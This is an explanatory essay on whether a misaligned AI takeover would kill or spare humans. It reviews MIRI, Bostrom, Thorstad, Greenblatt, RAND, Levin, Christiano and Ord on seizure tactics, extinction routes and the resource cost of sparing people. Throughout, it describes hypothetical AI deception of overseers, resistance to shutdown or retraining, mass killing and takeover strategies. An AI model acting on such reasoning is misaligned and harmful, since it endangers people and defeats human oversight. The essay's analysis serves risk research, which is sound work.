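# Could AI systems take over and leave humans alive?

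## What an AI takeover that spares humans would mean

In an AI takeover, AI systems that no human group controls would gain effectively all power over the world's affairs. Researchers have discussed the possibility for decades, mostly as a danger that would come with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Many expect that a takeover would end in human extinction, while others think the AI systems could let most people live.

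The best-known case for extinction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares heads. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI's *The Problem* lays out the steps. Developers train a superintelligence whose goals differ from the ones they intended, because training shapes outward behaviour but doesn't let them install a particular goal or check that it is there. The system behaves well while humans can still stop it, and meanwhile gains the means to win. As a lower bound on its abilities, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, fitting about two hundred years of thinking into a week. The system then strikes,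 or reaches a position where nobody can remove it. People die because it eliminates them as possible rivals, or because its factories use up or ruin what they need to live.

An AI takeover would not require malice. MIRI compares such an AI to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because captures help it win. The AI would not need feelings to have a goal, either. It has a goal in this sense if it keeps steering the world toward a particular outcome and finds a new route whenever something blocks the old one.

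### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Two ideas support the scenario, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both their standard form. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could therefore be very good at planning and use all of that skill to calculate the digits of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

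Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent being would not necessarily work out what is right and act on it, even if there were moral facts that moved every fully rational agent. It could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty responds to such facts.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it doesn't address how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. He allows that deliberate effort might produce one that values human welfare, though he thought one that values only calculating pi would probably be easier to build. The thesis implies that benevolence doesn't come automatically with intelligence, but it leaves open how much a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict seriously with what its developers intended, would care about people.

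Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom's list of these intermediate goals includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI with a modest final goal can have reason to seek more resources. An AI that wants only to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck the count, and it would have no reason to stop if using them had no downside for it. An AI that cared about a single small region of space could still want the rest of the cosmos as material for defending that region. Bostrom names exceptions, such as an agent that has no easy way to expand or one that faces rivals of similar strength.

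Bostrom applies this reasoning to humans, writing that they "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". An AI might cooperate with people for years because cooperation served its goal, then turn on them once it expected to do better without them.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the instrumental convergence argument does not go far enough to support the extinction scenario. Bostrom moves from the claim that power would help agents reach their goals to the claim that many agents would probably pursue it. The extinction scenario needs the stronger claim that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other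 people's welfare. An AI with several goals might hold back in the same way. Slight misalignment does not change that, since even an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or one that values something else so highly that the gains outweigh that concern.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors on that scale. As evidence, he describes asking GPT-4o, a model he calls far from the best, whether a superintelligence in a hurry to cure cancer should give every living person tumours for research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is thin evidence because it is one chat model's answer to a hypothetical question. MIRI's general reply is that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values the test is about. But Thorstad's logical point does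 not depend on the anecdote.

He questions the claim that AI systems would try to take over at all, but the gap he identifies also applies to what an AI would do after a takeover. By then, the AI would already have put power above human self-rule. Human bodies, farmland and air might be useful to it, but it would not follow that the AI would take them. That depends on what else it values and what it would lose by leaving them alone. An AI could care too little about human freedom to refrain from seizing power, yet care enough about human lives to accept a small loss to spare them.

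### Who holds power and who is alive

Many arguments about AI risk don't separate an AI takeover from human extinction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out, is more careful than most. One premise is that power-seeking by misaligned systems will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, and another is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Neither premise mentions anyone dying. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, instead defends a single conclusion, "the permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction". Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates even AI empowerment from human disempowerment and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. Journalism has the same difficulty. Reporting on public warnings from Anthropic researchers in September 2026,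 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and a loss of control over society to others.

Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humans' ability to decide their collective future. Extinction, the death of every human, always involves disempowerment, but humans could also be disempowered and survive.

| | Humans alive | Humans extinct |
|---|---|---|
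| **No AI takeover** | In control and alive: AI systems do most of the world's research, and governments can still correct them or switch them off. | Dead without a takeover: a terrorist group uses AI to design a pathogen, and the pathogen kills everyone. |
| **AI takeover** | Without power but alive: AI systems run the armies, factories and power grids, while people live in a reserve and have no say in anything beyond it. | Dead after a takeover: AI-run industry grows until its waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable. |

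The pathogen case matters because an estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone may include it, but preventing a takeover would not prevent it. People could also lose their say without any seizure of power, by handing over work and decisions to AI systems in many small steps. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It might leave people about as powerless as those in the reserve.

A takeover spares humans if most people alive at the time survive it, however much power they lose. By this definition, a takeover that killed 40% of people, or more than three billion, would still count as sparing humans. One that left only a few thousand survivors would not count, even though humans would not be extinct.

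The chance that an AI takeover causes extinction can differ from its expected fatalities, which are the share of people killed, averaged over the possible outcomes and weighted by their probability. If a takeover is equally likely to kill everyone or no one, expected fatalities and the chance of extinction are both 50 percent. If it is certain to kill exactly half of the population, expected fatalities are still 50 percent, but the chance of extinction is zero.

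### What counts as a takeover, a death and an extinction

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives unusually explicit rules for these terms in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with a one-in-four chance of extinction.

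Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. The systems must have gone egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other human group may control them, so a general who conquers the world with obedient AI would not count. He excludes cases in which AI systems get their power from humans through payment or trade and largely keep their side of the deals. This makes his definition narrower than the general one, which depends only on who ends up with power. He also excludes futures in which digital post-humans, such as emulations of human minds, hold an appreciable share of power.

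Besides the death of the body, his rule counts as death any change that an AI makes to a person without informed consent, if the person would consider the change about as bad as dying or if it turns them into someone extremely different. His example is an AI that rewires everybody's brain so that they strongly approve of the AI. Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, counts as death only if the person did not consent to it and would reject it on reflection.

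Extinction then requires that the takeover cause every human in the universe to be dead, in this extended sense, within 300 years. It is not extinction if people make an informed choice to stop existing or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. An extinction still counts if the AI later simulates new humans who do not descend from the old ones in any real sense.

These rules can give surprising results. Suppose an AI, in a hurry to build over the Earth's surface, scans every living person without asking, destroys the bodies and runs the copies in comfortable surroundings. Months later, nearly all the copies say they are glad it happened, and the originals would have agreed on reflection. Someone applying Greenblatt's rule would count few deaths and no extinction. A biologist counting living members of *Homo sapiens* would find none. Someone who required consent beforehand would count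 about eight billion killings. All three could agree on every physical fact and on the probability of this future, and still classify it in opposite ways.

The same problem came up in the discussion beneath *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One commenter thought most people, given their current beliefs, would regard such an upload as closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt replied that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths would not change his estimates much, since keeping people physically alive takes an AI only slightly more resources, and an AI that cared about people at all would probably respect such a basic wish. But elsewhere in the thread, he attributed much of a revision to his estimates to uncertainty about what counts as extinction, which is hard to reconcile with that reply. An estimate of extinction after a takeover means little unless its author says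 how uploads are counted.

### What would kill people and what would keep them alive

Greenblatt agrees with MIRI that everyone would die if AI systems held effectively all power, cared nothing for human survival and had no outside incentive to protect it. But he disputes how likely such complete indifference is.

Greenblatt distinguishes three causes of death. First, the takeover itself could kill people, because mass killing might make it more likely to succeed or make power easier to keep afterwards, and failed attempts along the way could kill many more. Second, very fast growth of AI-run factories, energy use and space activity after a takeover could boil the oceans or consume the biosphere, killing people as a side effect. Third, an AI might want people dead or drastically altered. Greenblatt thinks this last cause is unlikely but does not dismiss it, because humans feature so heavily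 in AI training data that a system could develop odd preferences about them.

But an AI might also have reasons to spare people. It might care about human survival for its own sake, if only slightly. It might gain more by trading with living humans than by overpowering them. Or other parties might give it an incentive to spare people. These could be alien civilisations that it expects to meet, or parties it can never contact, through acausal trade, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reject these hopes. *Its Favorite Things*, an online supplement to their book, argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem an AI might have, and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

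The strength of an AI's motive for sparing humans also matters. Greenblatt expects that even a very weak preference for human survival could protect people from industrial expansion, because protecting them would delay the expansion only briefly. But it would do little to restrain an AI that needed to kill people to win, or one that wanted to remake them against their will.

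## How many people would die while AI systems seized power

Whether an AI would have to kill people to seize power depends mostly on how much stronger it was than humans. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks that the seizure could kill most of humanity or almost no one, and that weaker AI systems would probably kill more.

### When killing would help an AI win

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has also argued that weak AI systems could be especially lethal. An AI only slightly ahead of humanity would be at risk from people, who might launch missiles, sabotage its data centres or build a competing AI. Killing most of them might be its easiest way to win. It might also threaten mass killing to make governments back down, and carry out the threat if they refused. A far stronger AI could make people harmless using a tiny fraction of its resources, so it would gain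 almost nothing by killing them.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a weak AI has a 60 percent chance of winning without mass killing and an 80 percent chance with it. Killing adds 20 percentage points to its chance of winning, so the AI will avoid mass killing only if it values human lives at more than a fifth of what it hopes to gain from power. Suppose a much stronger AI has a 99.9999 percent chance of winning without killing anyone. Killing can add at most one chance in a million, so this AI will spare people if it values their lives at just over a millionth of what it hopes to gain.

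Even a weak AI might prefer a settlement to a war, since a war would do both sides great harm. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a bargaining model to examine why they might fight anyway. He argues that two familiar causes of war are especially likely to arise between humans and AI with broadly human capabilities. The first is bad information, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides would analyse the same evidence differently. Misjudging the other side's strength is most dangerous when the two are close enough in strength for each to think it could win. The second is a commitment problem, which means that a side can't convincingly promise to keep a deal that it would later benefit from breaking.

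An AI that had won would still have some reason to kill people, because survivors could threaten it until it had total control. They might try to build a rival superintelligence, for example. But the AI could watch people instead of killing them, which would take fewer resources as the AI got stronger. An advanced AI society could assign several AI guards to every human, and the guards would need few resources compared with feeding that person.

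An AI might also need people to run the power stations, repair the data centres and manufacture chips until robots could do it. If it killed those workers too early, it would shut itself down. It might also want human allies during the transition, and could lose their support if it killed people on a mass scale. How long it would need workers depends on robotics. A paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, warns that hostile AI systems might one day need only a software update to control millions of robots.

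Greenblatt compares a takeover to a coup. Coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and avoiding bloodshed is often their leaders' best strategy. Critics reply that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI would not need any. Greenblatt accepts that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps coup leaders, but he thinks an AI could often do better by waiting. He points to *AI 2027*, a 2025 fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems gain power gradually. Killing large numbers of people early on would risk a stronger human response, and by the end the AI systems are so powerful that killing people makes almost no difference to their chances of taking over.

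Greenblatt expects AI to advance fairly gradually, so the first AI systems able to attempt a takeover might be only a little stronger than humanity. Killing people would help them most at that point, so it matters to his view whether they would wait. A patient AI could hold off until it was much stronger, but one that expected its developers to retrain or replace it next month would risk losing its chance if it waited.

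Some takeover attempts would probably fail, and those could also kill many people. Axios reported in September 2026 that the International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities might improve at different rates, so a system could become able to do enormous damage before it could plan well enough to take over. Greenblatt adds that the danger grows with the number of rogue AI systems, because at least one is more likely to benefit from mass death. Even safety measures that only delayed a takeover could therefore save many lives by preventing these earlier disasters.

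Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems take over and industrial expansion does not cause extinction, the seizure of power would kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. He bases these figures on his judgement of how often an AI would be weak enough to gain from killing people but strong enough to succeed, not on a model.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for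 scenarios that would disprove it. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The RAND team examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They were most confident about nuclear war, which they thought would probably not cause extinction even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, RAND also concluded that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because of the safeguards in command systems. This second conclusion is less durable than the first, because it could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or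 if an AI gained unauthorised access. Neither change would make the existing warheads more destructive.

Pathogens worried the team more. Vermeer notes that even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors might eventually be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

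The climate scenario came closest to disproving their hypothesis. Vermeer does not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, since people could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and deliberately mass-producing them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's description of this as "a true extinction threat". However, the team found it unclear what part AI would play.

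They concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping while it avoided detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. The last requirement is a particular problem for an AI that still depends on human infrastructure. Once enough people had died, the power and data centres it relied on would almost certainly shut down, before it had found all the survivors.

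The RAND study is much less reassuring about deaths than about extinction, since a disease that left 800,000 people alive would still have killed about eight billion. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a broader category than extinction, which includes events that kill "almost all" humans. RAND also acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everybody, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

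### Would the same limits hold for a superintelligence?

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that an advanced AI would not be restricted to the three methods RAND chose. Vermeer's team tried to predict the plans of something that might be far more intelligent than they were. One reader replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should name another method if it thought one existed. An unspecified method is hard to assess, but people's failure to think of one is weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail too.

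Some of RAND's limits would hold for any attacker. Intelligence alone would not increase the number of warheads, and even a superintelligence would face a population spread across the planet. Other limits depend on the attacker's abilities. A more capable AI would be better at deceiving people and hiding its work, and it could design robots to replace its human maintainers. Vermeer himself considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

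The Observatory's stronger objection is that an AI could take control first and decide later whether to kill anyone. RAND pictured an AI that had to prepare an extermination while human institutions still worked and might catch it. The Observatory compares a takeover of this kind to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The figure understates the deaths in the conquest, because German and Dutch forces had already been fighting for four days. Still, the country surrendered long before most of its people were in danger of dying. The worst killing came afterwards, when the occupiers and their collaborators deported most of the country's Jews to their deaths.

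An AI might need even less force than that. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people through the media until they did not resist, or steal money and hire them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* treats loss of control as a separate problem from extinction and calls the risk "increasingly plausible". Control could be fairly easy to lose even if killing everyone would be hard.

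Together, the two claims suggest that an AI would often have good reason to seize power without trying to kill everyone. Mass killing could expose its plans, destroy infrastructure it needed and still leave survivors, while persuasion and selective force might give it what it wanted. This is reassuring only about the takeover itself, because once the AI was in control, it could make weapons openly and take as long as it liked, and nobody could stop it. People could also die without the AI wanting them dead. RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be intentional applies only to the three methods RAND studied, not to the industrial expansion that might follow a takeover.

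### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Researcher John Clark Levin expects a hostile superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people would resist desperately if they saw, for example, that the oceans were about to boil. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while others survived, the AI would need an oddly precise level of concern for humans, strong enough to make it choose a less efficient, nonlethal way to take power but too weak to make it mind the deaths that followed.

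Levin also expects human defences to fail all at once. During a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep many sick people alive. If patients overwhelm the hospitals and the factories close, deaths can suddenly rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but if the army loses, massacres may soon follow. Levin thinks a superintelligence would either be defeated early or break through human defences, after which nothing would prevent it from killing everyone.

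Levin compares the likely pattern of deaths to that of airliner accidents. The great majority of these accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill at least one person, about half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill something like 35 or 50 percent, because very few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash just violent enough to kill half the passengers. Levin believes that, similarly, very few combinations of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity. A well-constrained or fairly benevolent AI would kill few people, while a hostile one could soon have the means to kill everyone many times over. He gives only an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence would kill between 1 and 99 percent of people.

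The comparison with airliners is weak because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, whereas people live in very different places and would not all face the same danger at once. RAND's team found that this was a major reason extinction would be difficult. Some of history's worst disasters also ended before killing everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and the rest survived without having stopped it. A collapse of power grids and supply chains could kill billions, but it might also disable an AI that still relied on them. Levin's argument is stronger for an AI that no longer needs human infrastructure and keeps looking for survivors.

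Whether it would keep looking depends on why it was killing people. An AI that killed to win would have less reason to continue once further deaths no longer improved its chances. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90 percent of people would help an AI more than killing 30 percent. If not, the killing might stop at 30 percent. Levin is less willing to assume that an AI would calculate this way. He observes that when current AI systems defy people, they have often slipped into a hallucinatory or openly malicious persona. A much more powerful AI in such a state might try to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

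Greenblatt's guesses are more compatible with a takeover that kills many people but not all. He expects the seizure of power to kill 25 percent of people on average, and a 5 percent chance of extinction accounts for only 5 of those 25 percentage points. The other 20 points come from cases with survivors, in which about a fifth of people die on average. That average could also fit a pattern much like Levin's, in which one such takeover in five kills nearly everyone and the others kill hardly anyone. Levin also groups extinction with cases in which an AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity alive in zoo-like conditions. Greenblatt would not count those cases as extinction, so the two disagree partly about how to classify a world with very few survivors.

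## What happens to humans after a takeover, and what sparing them would cost

After taking over, an AI would no longer need to kill anyone to gain power, but people could still die from what it did next. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the most likely outcome as an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". Whether that happens depends partly on how much the AI would lose by leaving people alone.

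### An AI with no interest in people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that an AI indifferent to human survival would kill everyone for several separate reasons, so removing one of them would not save anybody.

Soares starts with the energy stored in living things, which an AI could burn to think faster or launch its spacecraft sooner. He recalls, though he says he has not checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. If that is right, all life on Earth holds at most about ten days' worth of the planet's sunlight, an amount of energy the sun gives off in less than half a millisecond. An indifferent AI would still take the biosphere if it held more energy than extracting it would use, because the AI could take the sun's energy as well.

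An AI could kill people without attacking them by building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that captures a star's whole output. Earth would then freeze. The solar system probably contains enough material for this, since Mercury, Venus and Mars together would make a shell nearly three centimetres thick at Mercury's distance from the sun. An AI might also want the sun's matter. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) notes that the sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy contained in its mass.

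Soares's other reason is that survivors might build a rival superintelligence, which could threaten the first even if people alone could not. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill people than to secure everything it owned against an unknown rival, or to monitor people closely enough to stop them despite their efforts to evade it.

In a reply beneath the post, Christiano says he thinks a much more important and more plausible danger than the Dyson sphere is that the byproducts of very fast industrial growth could wreck Earth's climate. Waste heat alone could do it, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts of power and that Earth intercepts about 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight. After fourteen doublings of human energy use, industry would therefore produce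 as much heat as the planet receives from the sun, making Earth more than 50°C hotter. If AI-run industry doubled every month, it would reach that point in little more than a year.

### The price in sunlight

If the AI built a Dyson sphere, it could spare people by leaving a gap for the light that falls on Earth. The size of that gap is a matter of geometry. Seen from the sun, Earth is a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's share of the sun's output is the first area divided by the second:

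πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky (2024) uses the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

People would need much less than that to stay alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 billion watts would power everyone's body. That is about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food and keeping people warm would take more, but even a thousand times as much power would be less than half a percent of that sunlight.

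These are shares of a single star, and the AI might be able to reach many others. Ord estimates that the "affectable universe" (everything that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach) contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least a billion trillion stars. An AI that expected to use most of them could give up the whole sun and lose at most a billionth of a trillionth of its eventual resources.

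### The price in time

Such an AI would lose far more by delaying its expansion into space than by giving up the sun. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep passing out of reach. The affectable universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by roughly one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about three divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year.

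If the AI set out a month later, it would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion of what it could reach, or a quarter of a galaxy. That is still more than ten billion times what it would lose by giving up the sun forever. The sun matters to an AI that wants to expand quickly mainly because solar energy could help it set out sooner.

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He estimates that an AI would gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources by killing people. At Ord's rate, that range corresponds to delays of about two days to five years. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual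 resources this way, which is consistent with Ord's rate, at which even a full year's delay would lose it only a fifth of a billionth.

The length of the delay is less certain than how much the AI would lose by it. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt models how quickly AI-run industry would grow on Earth or how soon it could move into space. Christiano thinks MIRI's view of how fast AI would advance implies a delay of hours or days. In that case the AI would lose even less by sparing people, though they would have less time before industry made the planet uninhabitable.

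How much an AI would lose by sparing humans also depends on some assumptions about the universe. Ord warns that his limits might not apply if the expansion of space is not accelerating. The speed of the AI's spacecraft hardly matters, because the proportion lost to delay is similar at any speed between 2 percent and 100 percent of the speed of light. Competition from aliens would matter more. If other civilisations already held everything more than a billion light years away, the loss from a year's delay would be about three parts in a billion, which is fifteen times as much as before but still very little.

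An AI might even gain by delaying its expansion into space. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord advises humanity against a "grand strategy of haste" because the relative loss from each year of delay is small. In a later paper, he adds that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion. An AI could reason the same way, and might wait for reasons unrelated to people.

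### Earth, shelters and uploads

The AI could save people without saving their planet. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very weak motive for keeping humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while it kept people in a shelter. It might also keep them only as uploads. He ranks the options by cost:

| What the AI preserves | What it gives up | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost |
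|---|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Fast industrial growth on the planet, and the use of its material | Probably less than one billionth of the AI's eventual resources |
| People's bodies, in shelters | Some time, and the power and materials for air, food and warmth | Less than preserving Earth |
| People as uploads only | The time to scan people, and the computers to run them | Perhaps one trillionth, and possibly less |

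At Ord's rate, a trillionth is equivalent to about two days' delay. These figures are guesses, but their ranking is more certain than their exact values. An AI that preserved Earth would normally preserve its people too. People in shelters need living space and life support that software does not.

How people survived could therefore depend on how strongly the AI was motivated to spare them. If it would give up a billionth of its resources for them, they might keep their planet, but if it would give up only a trillionth, they might have to live as software, which some would regard as death.

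The resources needed to spare humans also depend on when the AI acts. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that would pay one dollar for a person's survival while its industry was rapidly taking Earth apart. Breathable air and food would by then be complex, expensive products, and a dollar would not buy a place in a space habitat. An AI that cared slightly about people would have to plan for their survival before it began dismantling the planet.

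### When an AI would have to pay more

An AI that cares about the very long run loses little by sparing people, but an impatient one could lose a lot. Suppose an AI values anything it gets a year from now at 1 percent less than the same thing today. It would then lose about one part in 1,200 of that value from a month's delay, roughly 50 million times the fraction of reachable galaxies lost in that month. Greenblatt thinks a slight motive to spare people might fail to protect them if the AI's loss from a month's delay were much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of only a few thousandths of a percent a year would produce a loss that large.

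But impatience would also make a takeover less attractive, because much of what the AI wanted would lose its value if the takeover took years. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would be more likely to accept a deal from humans. The AI systems that would lose the most by sparing people are therefore less likely to be the ones in power, though an AI might be patient enough to wait for a takeover to succeed and still dislike a further delay.

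An AI system could lose much more by sparing humans if it were racing other AI systems. Christiano considers such a race the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If all the systems delayed their expansion by a few days, they would lose almost nothing in the long run, but if only one delayed, its rivals could take a much larger share.

Suppose two AI systems have equally large industries that double every week, and they will divide all future resources in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a week to protect people, it ends up half as large as the other, and its share falls from a half to a third. A single AI with no rivals would lose about one part in 260 billion of those resources from the same pause. With a rival, even an AI that cared quite strongly about people might decide that protecting them meant giving up too much.

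The AI systems could avoid this by agreeing that everyone would pause, which would keep the balance between them the same. Each would then lose only the tiny share that comes from starting later. They would have to trust or check each other, and at least one would have to care enough about humans to raise the subject. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* imagined AI systems negotiating a division of the universe and forgetting to include humanity.

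Soares thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage and end the race, so he does not expect long fights over resources. On this one point, his view is less frightening than Christiano's, because a lone AI with a slight preference for human survival could act on it without falling behind a rival.

Sparing humans could also take more resources because they might try to build a rival AI. The researcher Carl Shulman, who largely agrees with Christiano, replied to Soares that the increase would be small, because an AI society could guard everyone with the same robots and software it already had everywhere else. If each person had five AI guards, and each guard ran on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, the guards would use as much power as that person's body. Guarding everyone would then take another 800 billion watts, a negligible part of the sun's output.

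Monitoring people works best once the AI has a large industry. Suppose that, soon after a takeover, an AI could process only ten million billion tokens, or short pieces of text, in six months. Divided among eight billion people, that would be about five tokens per person per minute, or three or four words of conversation. The AI would have to be selective. It might watch chip factories and data centres closely and ignore most people, because a rival superintelligence would need a lot of computing power. One reader suggested that it could also destroy the technology that people would need, but most people depend on global supply chains and many would die without them.

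Guarding people would take power, and it would also leave some risk, because even good guards could fail. If an AI valued human survival at a billionth of everything else it wanted, a one-in-a-million chance that people would ruin its plans would be reason enough to kill them. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. But if the trouble meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion risk would be an expected loss 60 times as large as the loss from a month's delay. Shulman's argument shows that guards would take few resources to run, but for an AI that cared only slightly about human survival, the guards' reliability would matter more.

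Finally, an AI might fail to do something it wanted to do, even if it would take few resources. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well when these have little to do with their other work, because keeping track of such a task takes more effort than doing it. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, and considers it unlikely that an AI would care slightly about people, know that it did and never get round to saving them.

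Greenblatt estimates a chance of around 20 percent that a slight motive to spare humans would be too weak, for reasons such as impatience, neglect and races between AI systems. He lowers this to about 15 percent because some AI systems might care much more than that. Allowing for the chance that the AI does not care at all, he guesses that industrial expansion has a 25 percent chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance of causing extinction, and that it would kill about 30 percent of people on average. These numbers would change a great deal if he considered races between AI systems as dangerous as Christiano does.

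### Why a low price is not enough

Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight disputes the claim that superintelligences would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. He attributes this claim to supporters of faster AI development. He compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods businessman. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he would have to want to, and the stranger should not expect it.

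An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere would have slightly less energy for everything else, and would get nothing in return if it had no interest in anyone on Earth. Yudkowsky adds that even someone who spent $77 at a time on random things would be unlikely to buy any particular one, because he would run out of money before buying three billion of them.

Readers in the LessWrong discussion objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, around $100 million in total by one reader's estimate. Someone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others replied that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, and that an AI might likewise be generous towards something other than humans.

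Another reader thought the comparison should involve asking Arnault to let people keep something they already had, which he might well agree to even if he would refuse to give them money. There is also only one Earth to save, whereas giving $77 to every person alive would cost Arnault more than three times his fortune. These objections show that the comparison is a poor guide to how often the powerful make small concessions. But in all of them, Arnault is generous because of something he cares about, which is Yudkowsky's point.

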